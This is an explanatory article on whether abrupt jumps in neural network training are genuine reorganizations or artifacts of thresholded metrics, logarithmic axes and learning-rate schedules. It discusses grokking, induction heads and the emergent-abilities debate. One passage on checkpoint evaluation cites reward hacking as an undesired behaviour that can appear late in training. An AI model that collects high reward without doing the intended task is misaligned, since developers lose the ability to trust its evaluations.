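# Are sudden changes during neural network training real, or do they hide gradual progress?

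## The dispute over sudden change during training

Neural networks often seem to acquire a skill suddenly. A score stays near chance for thousands of training steps, then climbs close to perfect in a comparatively short stretch. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the network itself changes quickly, replacing one way of computing answers with another. Others think the network improves steadily throughout, and that the jump comes from the choice of score or plot.

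### Weights, steps and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training starts from random weights. At each *training step*, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how bad the outputs are (the *loss*), and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In most of the work discussed here, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A correct answer given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. *Accuracy*, a cruder measure, is the share of examples on which the network's top-ranked answer is right.

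During training, researchers save copies of the network's weights, called *checkpoints*, and can test each one later as if it were a finished network. They also fix a *random seed*, the number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end up with different weights and sometimes different skills.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give a clear example of the disputed pattern. They trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to read sixteen numbers, repeat the first one, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Every step used 256 fresh sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize. The loss stayed at a mediocre value for a while, a stretch known as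 a *plateau*. Then it fell quickly, and accuracy rose sharply. During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, which was the easy part, but it got most of the sums wrong.

### Three standard examples

The best-known case is *grokking*, in which a network generalizes to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the table of an operation such as division modulo 97, with half of the table held back. The network was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps, and came close to perfect on the held-back half only near a million.

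In a *sparse parity* task, the input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends only on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network must learn which k bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network learn such tasks abruptly, after a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. They also found that before the jump, the networks make progress that doesn't show up in the loss or the error.

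*Induction heads* are found in transformer language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's attention heads determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current output. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

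In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this ability as the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th. The gap rose from below 0.15 before the window to about 0.4 after it and stayed there for the rest of training. The overall loss curve also has a small bump at this point. Models with only one layer, which cannot form induction heads because the standard circuit needs two heads in successive layers, showed none of these changes. The team had direct causal evidence that the heads produce the ability in small models, but for large models the evidence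 was mostly that the two appeared together, and it came from only 15 checkpoints per model.

### How short is sudden?

Literal discontinuity is not at issue. Training moves in finite steps, and each step is small: with the optimizer and learning rate that Gopalani and Hu used, a single step shifts any one weight by something on the order of 0.0001. The loss is a continuous function of the weights, so it ordinarily moves in small increments too. (Accuracy on a finite test set always moves in jumps, one example at a time, but nobody argues about those.)

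The argument is about how short the change is compared with the wait before it. Let t₀ be the step at which a quantity starts to rise and t₁ the step at which it has nearly finished rising. The *relative width* of the transition is

w = (t₁ − t₀) / t₀

Suppose a network stays at chance accuracy for 10,000 steps and then climbs to near-perfect accuracy over the next 500. The relative width of this rise is 500/10,000, or 0.05. Few people would object to calling that abrupt, but the field has no agreed cut-off. Because real curves bend gradually, measuring the width also requires a convention for where the rise starts and ends, such as the points where the curve has completed 10% and 90% of its total rise.

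Two of the three standard examples are surprisingly gradual by this measure. Induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the change lasts as long as the wait before it, and w is about 1. In the division example of grokking, accuracy on the held-out half of the data starts to rise around step 100,000 and finishes near a million, so w is about 9. The formation of induction heads looks abrupt in large models because it happens only 1–2% of the way through training, so it takes up very little of a plot of the whole run. The grokking curve looks steep when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Both cases are still puzzling. In the grokking example, the network gets its training data right and then trains for some 99,000 more steps with almost no generalization, which needs explaining even though the eventual rise is gradual.

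Relative width describes a particular curve, not a network. In the same run, w can be 0.05 for accuracy and much larger for some quantity inside the network. The competing explanations differ on which curves are narrow.

### Three explanations

The *readout explanation* holds that the jump comes from how researchers score a smoothly changing quantity. Suppose the probability of the correct answer climbs from 0.05 to 0.45 while a wrong answer remains more likely. The loss on that example falls smoothly from 3.0 to 0.8, but accuracy stays at zero until the correct answer becomes the most likely one, then flips to one. Accuracy is a *thresholded metric*, which counts each answer as either right or wrong. The loss is a *continuous metric*, which changes a little when the probabilities change a little. The explanation is easy to test, because scoring the same checkpoints with a continuous metric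 should make the jump disappear. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the jump remains because the loss itself has the plateau and the drop.

*Hidden progress* is the claim that a network can advance internally even while its loss is flat. A network's *attention map* is the table of weights it gives to earlier tokens. For the pair-sum task, Gopalani and Hu knew which inputs each output should draw on, so they could compute the share of the total attention weight that fell on the right places. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely moving.

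The claim that gradual progress continues during a plateau is meaningful only if it refers to a quantity tied to the mechanism that later produces the right answers. Some quantity always rises steadily, such as the number of training steps, which explains nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include this requirement in their definition of a *progress measure*: a number computed from a model's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. They also observe that researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. This was easier for Gopalani and Hu, because their task determines in advance what the right attention map looks like.

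According to the *reorganization explanation*, the internal quantity changes abruptly too, because one mechanism replaces another over a short span. If so, measuring the mechanism directly at closely spaced checkpoints should show a transition about as narrow as the one in the loss. Induction heads are the usual candidate. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) scores each head by how much more attention it gives to the correct earlier label than to the incorrect one, and reports that the heads emerge together with a sudden drop in the loss. But Barez and colleagues cite the same work as showing that many individual heads develop the behaviour gradually, that their contributions largely add up, and that the sharp transition appears only in the total. The internal change can therefore look gradual or abrupt depending on whether one measures a single head or the sum.

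| Explanation | Thresholded metric | Continuous metric, such as the loss | Internal quantity tied to the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | jumps | moves smoothly | moves smoothly |
| Hidden progress | jumps | flat, then jumps | moves smoothly |
| Reorganization | jumps | flat, then jumps | jumps |

These explanations exclude one another if each is meant to account fully for a single jump in a single run, but some can be combined as partial explanations. Accuracy can change more steeply than the loss because of the threshold, while the loss changes more steeply than the attention map because of hidden progress. In that case, both the readout and hidden-progress explanations apply. Hidden progress could even be described as a readout explanation applied one level further inside the model, with the loss, rather than accuracy, as the misleading score.

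Hidden progress is also compatible with reorganization if a new mechanism grows slowly beside the old one and then quickly replaces it. Barez and colleagues describe grokking roughly this way, with a general solution building up while the network still relies on memorized answers.

The readout and reorganization explanations cannot both fully account for the same jump, because a mechanism that took over within a few steps and changed the answers would also show up in a continuous metric. Both can still be true of one network, for different skills.

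### Time, size and seed

The jumps discussed so far occur over training time, as researchers follow one network through its checkpoints. Much of the literature on "emergent abilities" instead concerns jumps with model size, where each point on the curve is a separate, fully trained network and the horizontal axis is the number of weights or the amount of computation. A third kind of jump appears when researchers repeat one recipe with many different seeds, and some runs finish with the skill while others finish without it, with few in between. The outcomes are then *bimodal*, meaning they fall into two separate clusters, and this can happen even if no single run changed quickly.

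Writers often switch between these axes. Gopalani and Hu introduce their study of training steps as an instance of abilities that arise with more parameters, data or steps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post by a co-author of the parity paper, moves from a jump during the training of the first GPT model to performance against training compute, then to grokking, and then to other researchers' argument about scoring and emergent abilities in large models. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is stricter. He defines an ability as the score of a sequence of models indexed by a parameter such as size, training time or context length, and he includes the sequence, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule in the definition. Under that definition, the claim that a model suddenly learned arithmetic is incomplete unless it specifies the axis.

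Scoring with a pass mark sharpens any smooth curve, whether the horizontal axis is model size or training time. But experimental results about model size do not by themselves show what happens during training. If the probability of the right answer rises smoothly across six fully trained models of increasing size, it may still have jumped during the training of each one, and comparing the final models would not show this.

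Conversely, a sudden change during training can produce a jump along another axis. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, the amount of text the network takes in at once. If researchers train networks with different context lengths for the same number of steps, the ones with short contexts will have the head and the ones with long contexts will lack it, so a plot of skill against context length will show a sharp drop. The drop is real, but its position depends on when the researchers stopped training.

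Random seeds complicate the dispute because the step at which a skill first appears, its *onset time*, can differ between runs. Power and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with three seeds and one set with seven. That is enough to establish that an effect recurs, but three runs are too few to tell whether outcomes form one cluster or two.

### Phase transitions and checkpoints

Many papers call these events "phase transitions". In physics, the term covers a change that becomes discontinuous only in the limit of infinite system size. Machine learning researchers mostly use it more loosely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from earlier theorists that, for deep networks, the phrase is a metaphor for a change of regime. Barez and colleagues use it for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internals "without assuming that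 they change simultaneously or discontinuously". A paper that reports a phase transition is therefore not necessarily claiming that the network suddenly reorganized, and it may not have tested for this.

The dispute matters in practice because developers partly judge a model by testing its checkpoints while training continues. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear with a little more training, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. Olsson and colleagues raise the same concern about undesired behaviour, and give reward hacking (collecting a high reward without doing the intended task) as an example of what can appear this way.

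What a developer should do depends on which explanation holds. If the jump comes from how performance is measured, the existing checkpoints already contain the warning, and a continuous metric will reveal it. If there is hidden progress, the checkpoints also contain the warning, but finding it requires knowing which internal quantity to measure. If the network reorganizes quickly, the last checkpoint before the change may look just like the earlier ones, so the spacing of the tests matters a great deal. Fifteen evenly spaced checkpoints leave gaps of about 7% of the run, and in a large model the whole period in which induction heads form would fit inside one gap.

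## How thresholded metrics produce apparent jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the best-known version of the readout explanation, applied to jumps across model size. A 2022 paper led by Jason Wei had defined emergent abilities as those that small language models lack and large ones have, and researchers had reported many cases in which performance stayed near chance across several sizes and then rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sharpness usually comes from the metric. Many of the sudden jumps become steady improvements when researchers score the same answers with a different metric.

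### All-or-nothing scoring of long answers

The argument starts from the loss. As the models in a family get larger, the average loss per token tends to fall smoothly, often close to a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of weights, c is a constant and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and their argument holds for any smooth decline in loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so that probability, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly as the loss falls.

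Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long, and that the researcher awards a point only if every token is right. This score is called *exact match*. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of earning the point is

exact match = p^L

For a ten-token answer, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
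|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five expected mistakes but adds less than three percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and adds 32 points. The third column is close to the metric that Schaeffer and colleagues propose instead, *token edit distance*, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

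Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.5 has a success rate of about one in a thousand, so on a test of 100 such questions it would score zero about nine times out of ten. A researcher would need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limited *resolution*, because with n questions the score can only move in steps of 1/n. They add that researchers often test too few large models to trace the upper part of the curve.

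"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" notes that its assumption that tokens are correct independently of one another is false. Dependence between tokens within an answer matters little, because each token's probability can be defined as the probability given that the earlier tokens were right, which makes the product exact. Differences between questions matter more. If every question has p = 0.5, the exact-match rate on ten-token answers is 0.001. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average p is the same, but the exact-match rate is 0.17. The long flat start in the formula therefore depends on the questions being about equally hard.

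### Scoring only the most likely answer

Exact match is steep but still continuous, as long as the model samples its answer from its own probabilities. Multiple-choice benchmarks are usually harsher, giving the model a point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

Take a question with two options, and suppose that the probability of the correct one goes through 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. The right-or-wrong score is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A change of 0.02 in the middle is worth a full point, and changes of 0.05 elsewhere are worth nothing. The *Brier score*, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls steadily over the same six values, from 0.36 to 0.16. (A lower Brier score is better.)

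The score on a single question does jump, but a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and that average jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same time. Zhao writes a benchmark score of this kind as the probability that a continuous underlying quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose the probability of the correct option follows a bell curve across questions, and its average rises from 0.46 to 0.54, passing a threshold of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.02, accuracy goes from about 2% to 98%. If it is 0.2, accuracy goes only from 42% to 58%, which would not look like a jump.

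### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They had each model multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply for the largest. Rescoring the same answers with token edit distance showed steady improvement with size. They then generated more test questions so that they could measure lower accuracies, and found that every model was above chance even under exact match. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

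"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results for the other model families with claimed emergent abilities, because the researchers couldn't query those models. The results came from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The paper looked for candidate jumps using a score that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed any candidates. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under exact match or the right-or-wrong multiple-choice score. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, since a metric applied to many tasks has more chances to show a jump.

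The rescoring test on BIG-Bench is more informative. LaMDA, a family of Google language models, showed emergent abilities on some tasks under the multiple-choice score, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same tasks with the Brier score. They also warn that a few jumps could appear by luck because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, though they put the total nearer a million.

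Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose, using image tasks for which they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the share of images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, for some cutoffs this share rose sharply at a certain network size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

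The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce an apparent jump, but they can't show that scoring caused the jumps in language models. The evidence for that is the rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA, which covers two arithmetic tasks and a few benchmark tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

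### From model size to training steps

All of these experiments compare trained models of different sizes. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish their subject from grokking, which happens within a single network during training.

The same arithmetic applies during training, because model size enters the formula only through the loss. At any checkpoint, exact match is approximately e^(−L × loss). For exact match to rise from 10% to 90%, L × loss has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, which is a 22-fold fall in the loss per token, whatever the length of the answer. If the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, the rise ends at 22 times the step at which it began, so the relative width w is about 21. If the loss falls with the inverse square root of the number of steps, w is in the hundreds. Longer answers delay the rise but do not make it narrower by this measure.

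When the loss follows a power law, exact match stays near zero for a long time, then takes far longer to rise. The metric does distort the underlying progress, but the result looks nothing like a network that stays at chance for 10,000 steps and is nearly perfect 500 steps later. On a plot of GPT-3 models, a rise that spans a 22-fold increase in weights can look like a single jump because the two largest models have 6.7 and 175 billion weights, a 26-fold gap.

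Exact-match accuracy can jump abruptly if the per-token probability rises linearly to 1. In that case, w is about 0.25 for ten-token answers and 0.02 for hundred-token answers. But loss curves usually flatten near their minimum, so a linear rise to 1 would be unusual.

A test of 100 questions misses small success rates at a training checkpoint just as it does in a finished model. Sparse sampling is easier to fix across checkpoints than across model sizes, because adding a size between 6.7 and 175 billion weights means training another network, while saving more checkpoints mostly takes disk space.

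The evidence that loss falls smoothly comes from the final losses of many trained models, not from the course of a single run, so it doesn't apply to changes during training. In both Gopalani and Hu's pair-sum task and sparse parity, the loss plateaus and then drops, so a continuous metric jumps there too. In grokking, Power and colleagues measured accuracy on both the training half and the held-out half of their division table, so the choice of metric can't explain why training accuracy rose about 99,000 steps before held-out accuracy.

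### Exam questions that stay at chance

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the readout explanation on checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or roughly 60 to 70 per model, and tested them on twelve benchmarks.

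On eight of the twelve tasks, performance improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in subjects from law to computer science; C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Performance on these four began to rise at about the same loss for all three models, whatever their size.

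Du and colleagues then rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss reached the tipping point, and only then began to rise. If the readout explanation were right about these tasks, the probability should have risen gradually while accuracy stayed flat.

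The other metric was the Brier score, and it did improve before the tipping point. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is no evidence that the models could answer the questions. For a question with several options, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

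(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75

on every question. A model that always puts all its confidence on option A scores 0 when A is correct, which is a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Neither model uses the content of the question. A network that drifts from always answering A towards spreading its bets evenly therefore halves its Brier score, smoothly, without learning to answer anything. Only a score below 0.75 is a sign of knowledge, and the checkpoints didn't get there until the tipping point.

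Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They infer from the reported scores that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, an even guess would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model does better than that, so the smooth curves would mostly show models approaching the score of an even guess.

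A similar objection applies to measuring only the loss on the correct option. Xia and colleagues had found that this loss falls steadily on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues point out that the loss on the wrong options was falling too, and that the two separated only towards the end of training. A model can get better at predicting the wording of exam answers in general, which lowers the loss on every option, without getting better at telling the right one from the others.

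The MMLU result is hard to attribute to scoring. With 14,042 questions, the sampling error on an accuracy of 25% is under half a percentage point, so even a small early gain would have been visible. Several of the eight benchmarks that improved from the start also use right-or-wrong accuracy. One of them, the reading-comprehension test RACE, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. If the scoring rule were enough to create the flat stretch, RACE should have had one too.

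However, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump, since performance "gradually climbs" after the tipping point. They also plotted performance against the loss instead of training steps, so it is hard to tell from the plots how long the change took. And all of their metrics use the networks' output, so knowledge could have been building up inside the networks without yet affecting any answer, as the hidden-progress explanation would predict.

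### Disputes over the re-plotted curves

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute the GPT-3 plots on several grounds.

One objection concerns token edit distance. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues conclude that the metric rewards answers that look like the right one, whether or not the model can do arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly reply that they wanted a stand-in for per-token accuracy, and edit distance is a good one. Still, the smooth curve is weaker evidence of gradual progress in arithmetic, because edit distance can improve as a model learns a series of shortcuts, even if it still cannot add. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model that has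 learned only that rule gets one digit in four right.

Berti and colleagues also object that the plot showing small models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which going from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as going from 10% to 100%. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and they ask why this shouldn't count as a significant jump. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because the readout explanation also predicts a huge rise in exact match. A per-digit accuracy of 0.55 gives 9% on four digits, and 0.99 gives 96%. The plots don't show whether per-digit accuracy itself rose smoothly between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, because there are no models in between.

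Berti and colleagues argue that the BIG-Bench analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues set the bar too high. By their account, it counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, and they think scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably qualify too. They give the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the emergence score is only (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5. Most people would call that series a jump, but 8.5 is well below even the cutoff of 20 that Berti and colleagues suggest. The example is therefore an argument against using this score on short series of models at any cutoff.

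A more serious difficulty is that continuous metrics also jump on some tasks. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post answering critics of the 2022 paper, Wei gives the example of transliterating text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink as models grow. He also plots several BIG-Bench metrics that award partial credit and finds that they rise sharply at the same model size.

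A jump under a partial-credit metric is weak evidence that the change is real, because some of these metrics are very steep. BLEU, a standard score for translations, compares runs of up to four words with a reference text, and a translation with no matching four-word run scores zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. A steep metric doesn't explain the jump in the phonetic-alphabet task, where the kink is in the loss. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions with model size and with the share of biographies, both visible in the loss on held-out data. They also cite experiments in which repeated runs split into successes and failures under a continuous score.

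### Tasks that need every step to be right

Wei's main reply is that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the exact score from smaller models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. (Du and colleagues' tipping point in the training loss is one attempt to find such a predictor.)

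Exact match is worth reporting because a user may rightly care that a model went from useless to reliable over a short stretch of training. But that jump is poor evidence that the network changed suddenly, because the probability of each correct digit may have been climbing the whole time.

Barak's Windows on Theory post gives an analogy in which the gradual and the sudden improvement are both real. An athlete in training can jump a little higher each month, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period.

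He then argues that the hurdle is often part of the task. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can throw off everything after it, so the model succeeds only if it gets every step right. The formula is the same p^L as before, with steps in place of tokens. For a 50-step argument, a success rate of 0.95 per step gives about 8% overall, 0.99 gives 61%, and 0.999 gives 95%. A proof with one false step is invalid however researchers score it, whereas requiring all ten digits of a sum is arguably the researcher's choice.

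Barak also points out that researchers often don't know how to break a task into steps until they have solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues could switch from exact match to edit distance because the parts of an arithmetic answer are obvious. When nobody has identified a task's parts, the success rate may be the only curve researchers can plot, even if it is the product of smooth curves for the individual parts. In that case, even an accurate forecast of a larger model's loss may not show which new tasks the model will solve.

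### Choosing the vertical axis

Rescaling the vertical axis can remove almost any jump. If a score rises throughout a run without pausing, replacing each value with the training step at which the run reached it turns the curve into a straight line, however abrupt the original was. Rescaling can also create a jump from a steadily rising score, by assigning 0 below a chosen threshold and 1 above it. Since a smooth metric is guaranteed to exist for any score that keeps rising, finding one is little evidence that the change was gradual unless there is a reason to prefer that metric.

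Relabelling cannot turn a fall into a rise, which is why Wei points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. It also cannot create change in a quantity that stays flat, such as the probability that Du and colleagues' early checkpoints assigned to the correct options.

Continuity alone is a weak reason to prefer a metric, because two continuous metrics can show the same progress differently. If the probability of a complete answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million and then to one in a thousand, a plot of the probability looks flat, while a plot of the log-probability rises in equal steps.

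A better reason is that the metric's zero point is meaningful for the task. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, when discussing the exchange between Schaeffer and colleagues and Du and colleagues, that a continuous curve can still contain a change that matters if it marks the move from below the chance baseline to above it. The correct-choice probability meets this test because a model with no knowledge of the question scores 0.25. The raw Brier score meets it only if the threshold is set at 0.75, its chance baseline.

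Among the output metrics, the loss is the best evidence of whether a network changes quickly. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so a steady fall in the loss on a task is direct evidence that training was steadily improving the network's answers there. But the loss measures only the network's output. Krakauer and colleagues, as summarized by Berti and colleagues, go further and argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. They hold that this requires identifying a mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour.

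## How the time axis, the learning rate and smoothing change a curve's shape

A loss curve can show training steps on a linear or a logarithmic scale. This choice affects how steep the curve looks, as do the learning rate, the smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints.

### Logarithmic step axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the stretch from step 100 to step 1,000 is as long as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000. A change that begins at step T and lasts d steps has a width on this axis of

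ln(T + d) − ln(T) = ln(1 + d/T) ≈ d/T

where the approximation works if d is small compared with T. A 500-step change has a width of 0.41 if it begins at step 1,000 and only 0.005 if it begins at step 100,000.

A logarithmic axis gives equal space to every change with the same relative width, w = d/T. In a well-known grokking run on modular addition, most of the generalization happens between steps 9,400 and 14,000. The table compares that change with two earlier ones of about the same relative width, on axes that end at step 14,000.

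| Change | Relative width w | Share of a linear axis | Share of a log axis starting at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 10 to 15 | 0.50 | 0.04% | 4% |
| Steps 1,000 to 1,500 | 0.50 | 4% | 4% |
| Steps 9,400 to 14,000 | 0.49 | 33% | 4% |

The grokking run's change appears as a slope across a third of the plot on the linear time axis, but it looks abrupt on the logarithmic one.

Both shares also depend on where the axis starts or ends. If the logarithmic axis starts at step 1,000 instead of step 1, the change takes up 15% of it. If the researchers train to step 40,000 and plot the whole run on a linear axis, the share falls from 33% to under 12%, because the axis now includes the long flat stretch after the change.

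A logarithmic axis can make steady progress look sudden. If a score rises at a constant rate from 0 at the start of training to 1 at step 14,000, it reaches 0.1 at step 1,400, which is 76% of the way along a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The plot therefore shows a long plateau and then a steep climb. In the division example of grokking, the rise in held-out accuracy takes up a sixth of a logarithmic axis and 90% of a linear one.

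Logarithmic axes are still sensible when waiting times differ by factors of ten or more, or when the loss follows a power law, which becomes a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses such axes to argue that language models go through an abrupt "loss deceleration" early in training, where the loss follows one straight line and then a shallower one. A steep fall followed by flattening on linear axes would be weak evidence for this, because every power law has that shape there. But a power law that levels off at a floor, L₀ + A·t^(−α), also bends from steep to shallow on logarithmic axes, so the argument depends on how sharp the bend is.

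### The learning rate as a clock

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually vary it during a run. If it doubles, the network covers roughly the same ground in half as many steps, and any change along the way looks about twice as steep. One correction is to replace the step count with *effective time*, the running sum of the learning rates so far:

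τ(t) = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_t

Here η₁ is the learning rate at step 1, and so on. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to measure training time in a formula for the loss. When steps are small, training approximates a continuous descent, and a step with learning rate η advances it by a time η. Two runs with the same sum should then have about the same loss. In the paper's experiments the losses were similar, but the remaining gap was too large to ignore.

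Most runs begin with a *warmup*, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak. The average rate during warmup is half the peak, so a warmup of W steps counts as W/2 steps at the peak rate. Luo and colleagues used a warmup of 2,160 steps, which counts as 1,080 steps at the peak rate, 270 from the first half and 810 from the second. Progress that is steady in effective time therefore speeds up when plotted against steps, and a skill that appears late in the warmup looks more sudden than it would at a constant rate.

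After the warmup, language-model developers often use a *cosine schedule*, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, usually to a tenth of its peak:

η_t = η_max × [0.55 + 0.45 × cos(πt/T)]

Here T is the total number of steps after warmup. Summing these learning rates puts 76% of the effective time in the first half of the steps and only 2% in the last tenth. A change that needs a fixed amount of effective time takes about ten times as many steps at the very end as at the start, so the schedule makes late changes look gradual when plotted against steps. Plotting against effective time corrects this, but it can make a slow improvement over the last tenth of the steps look like a jump, because those steps occupy 2% of the new axis.

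### Falls in loss that a rate cut causes

*Step decay* lowers the learning rate all at once. The cut slows training but also lowers the loss, and effective time explains only the slowdown.

Luo and colleagues compared a run that kept its learning rate at 0.0003 with one that switched to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. The 3,000 steps after the cut add as much effective time as 900 steps at the old rate, so if only effective time mattered, the second run at step 11,000 would match the first at step 8,900. Instead, the second run had a lower loss, and the gap between the runs at matching effective times grew from zero to about 0.09 before levelling off. According to the team's fitted curves, the gap reached about 0.05 in the first 100 steps after the cut. Those 100 steps have a relative width of about 0.01 compared with the 8,000 steps before the cut.

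The likely reason is that a high learning rate makes the weights overshoot and oscillate along the steepest directions of the loss. In the simplified model that Luo and colleagues analyse, a bowl-shaped loss with noisy updates, this oscillation raises the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate to 30% of its old value eventually removes 70% of that extra loss. The loss falls because the weights settle closer to the point they were already circling, without the network having to learn anything new.

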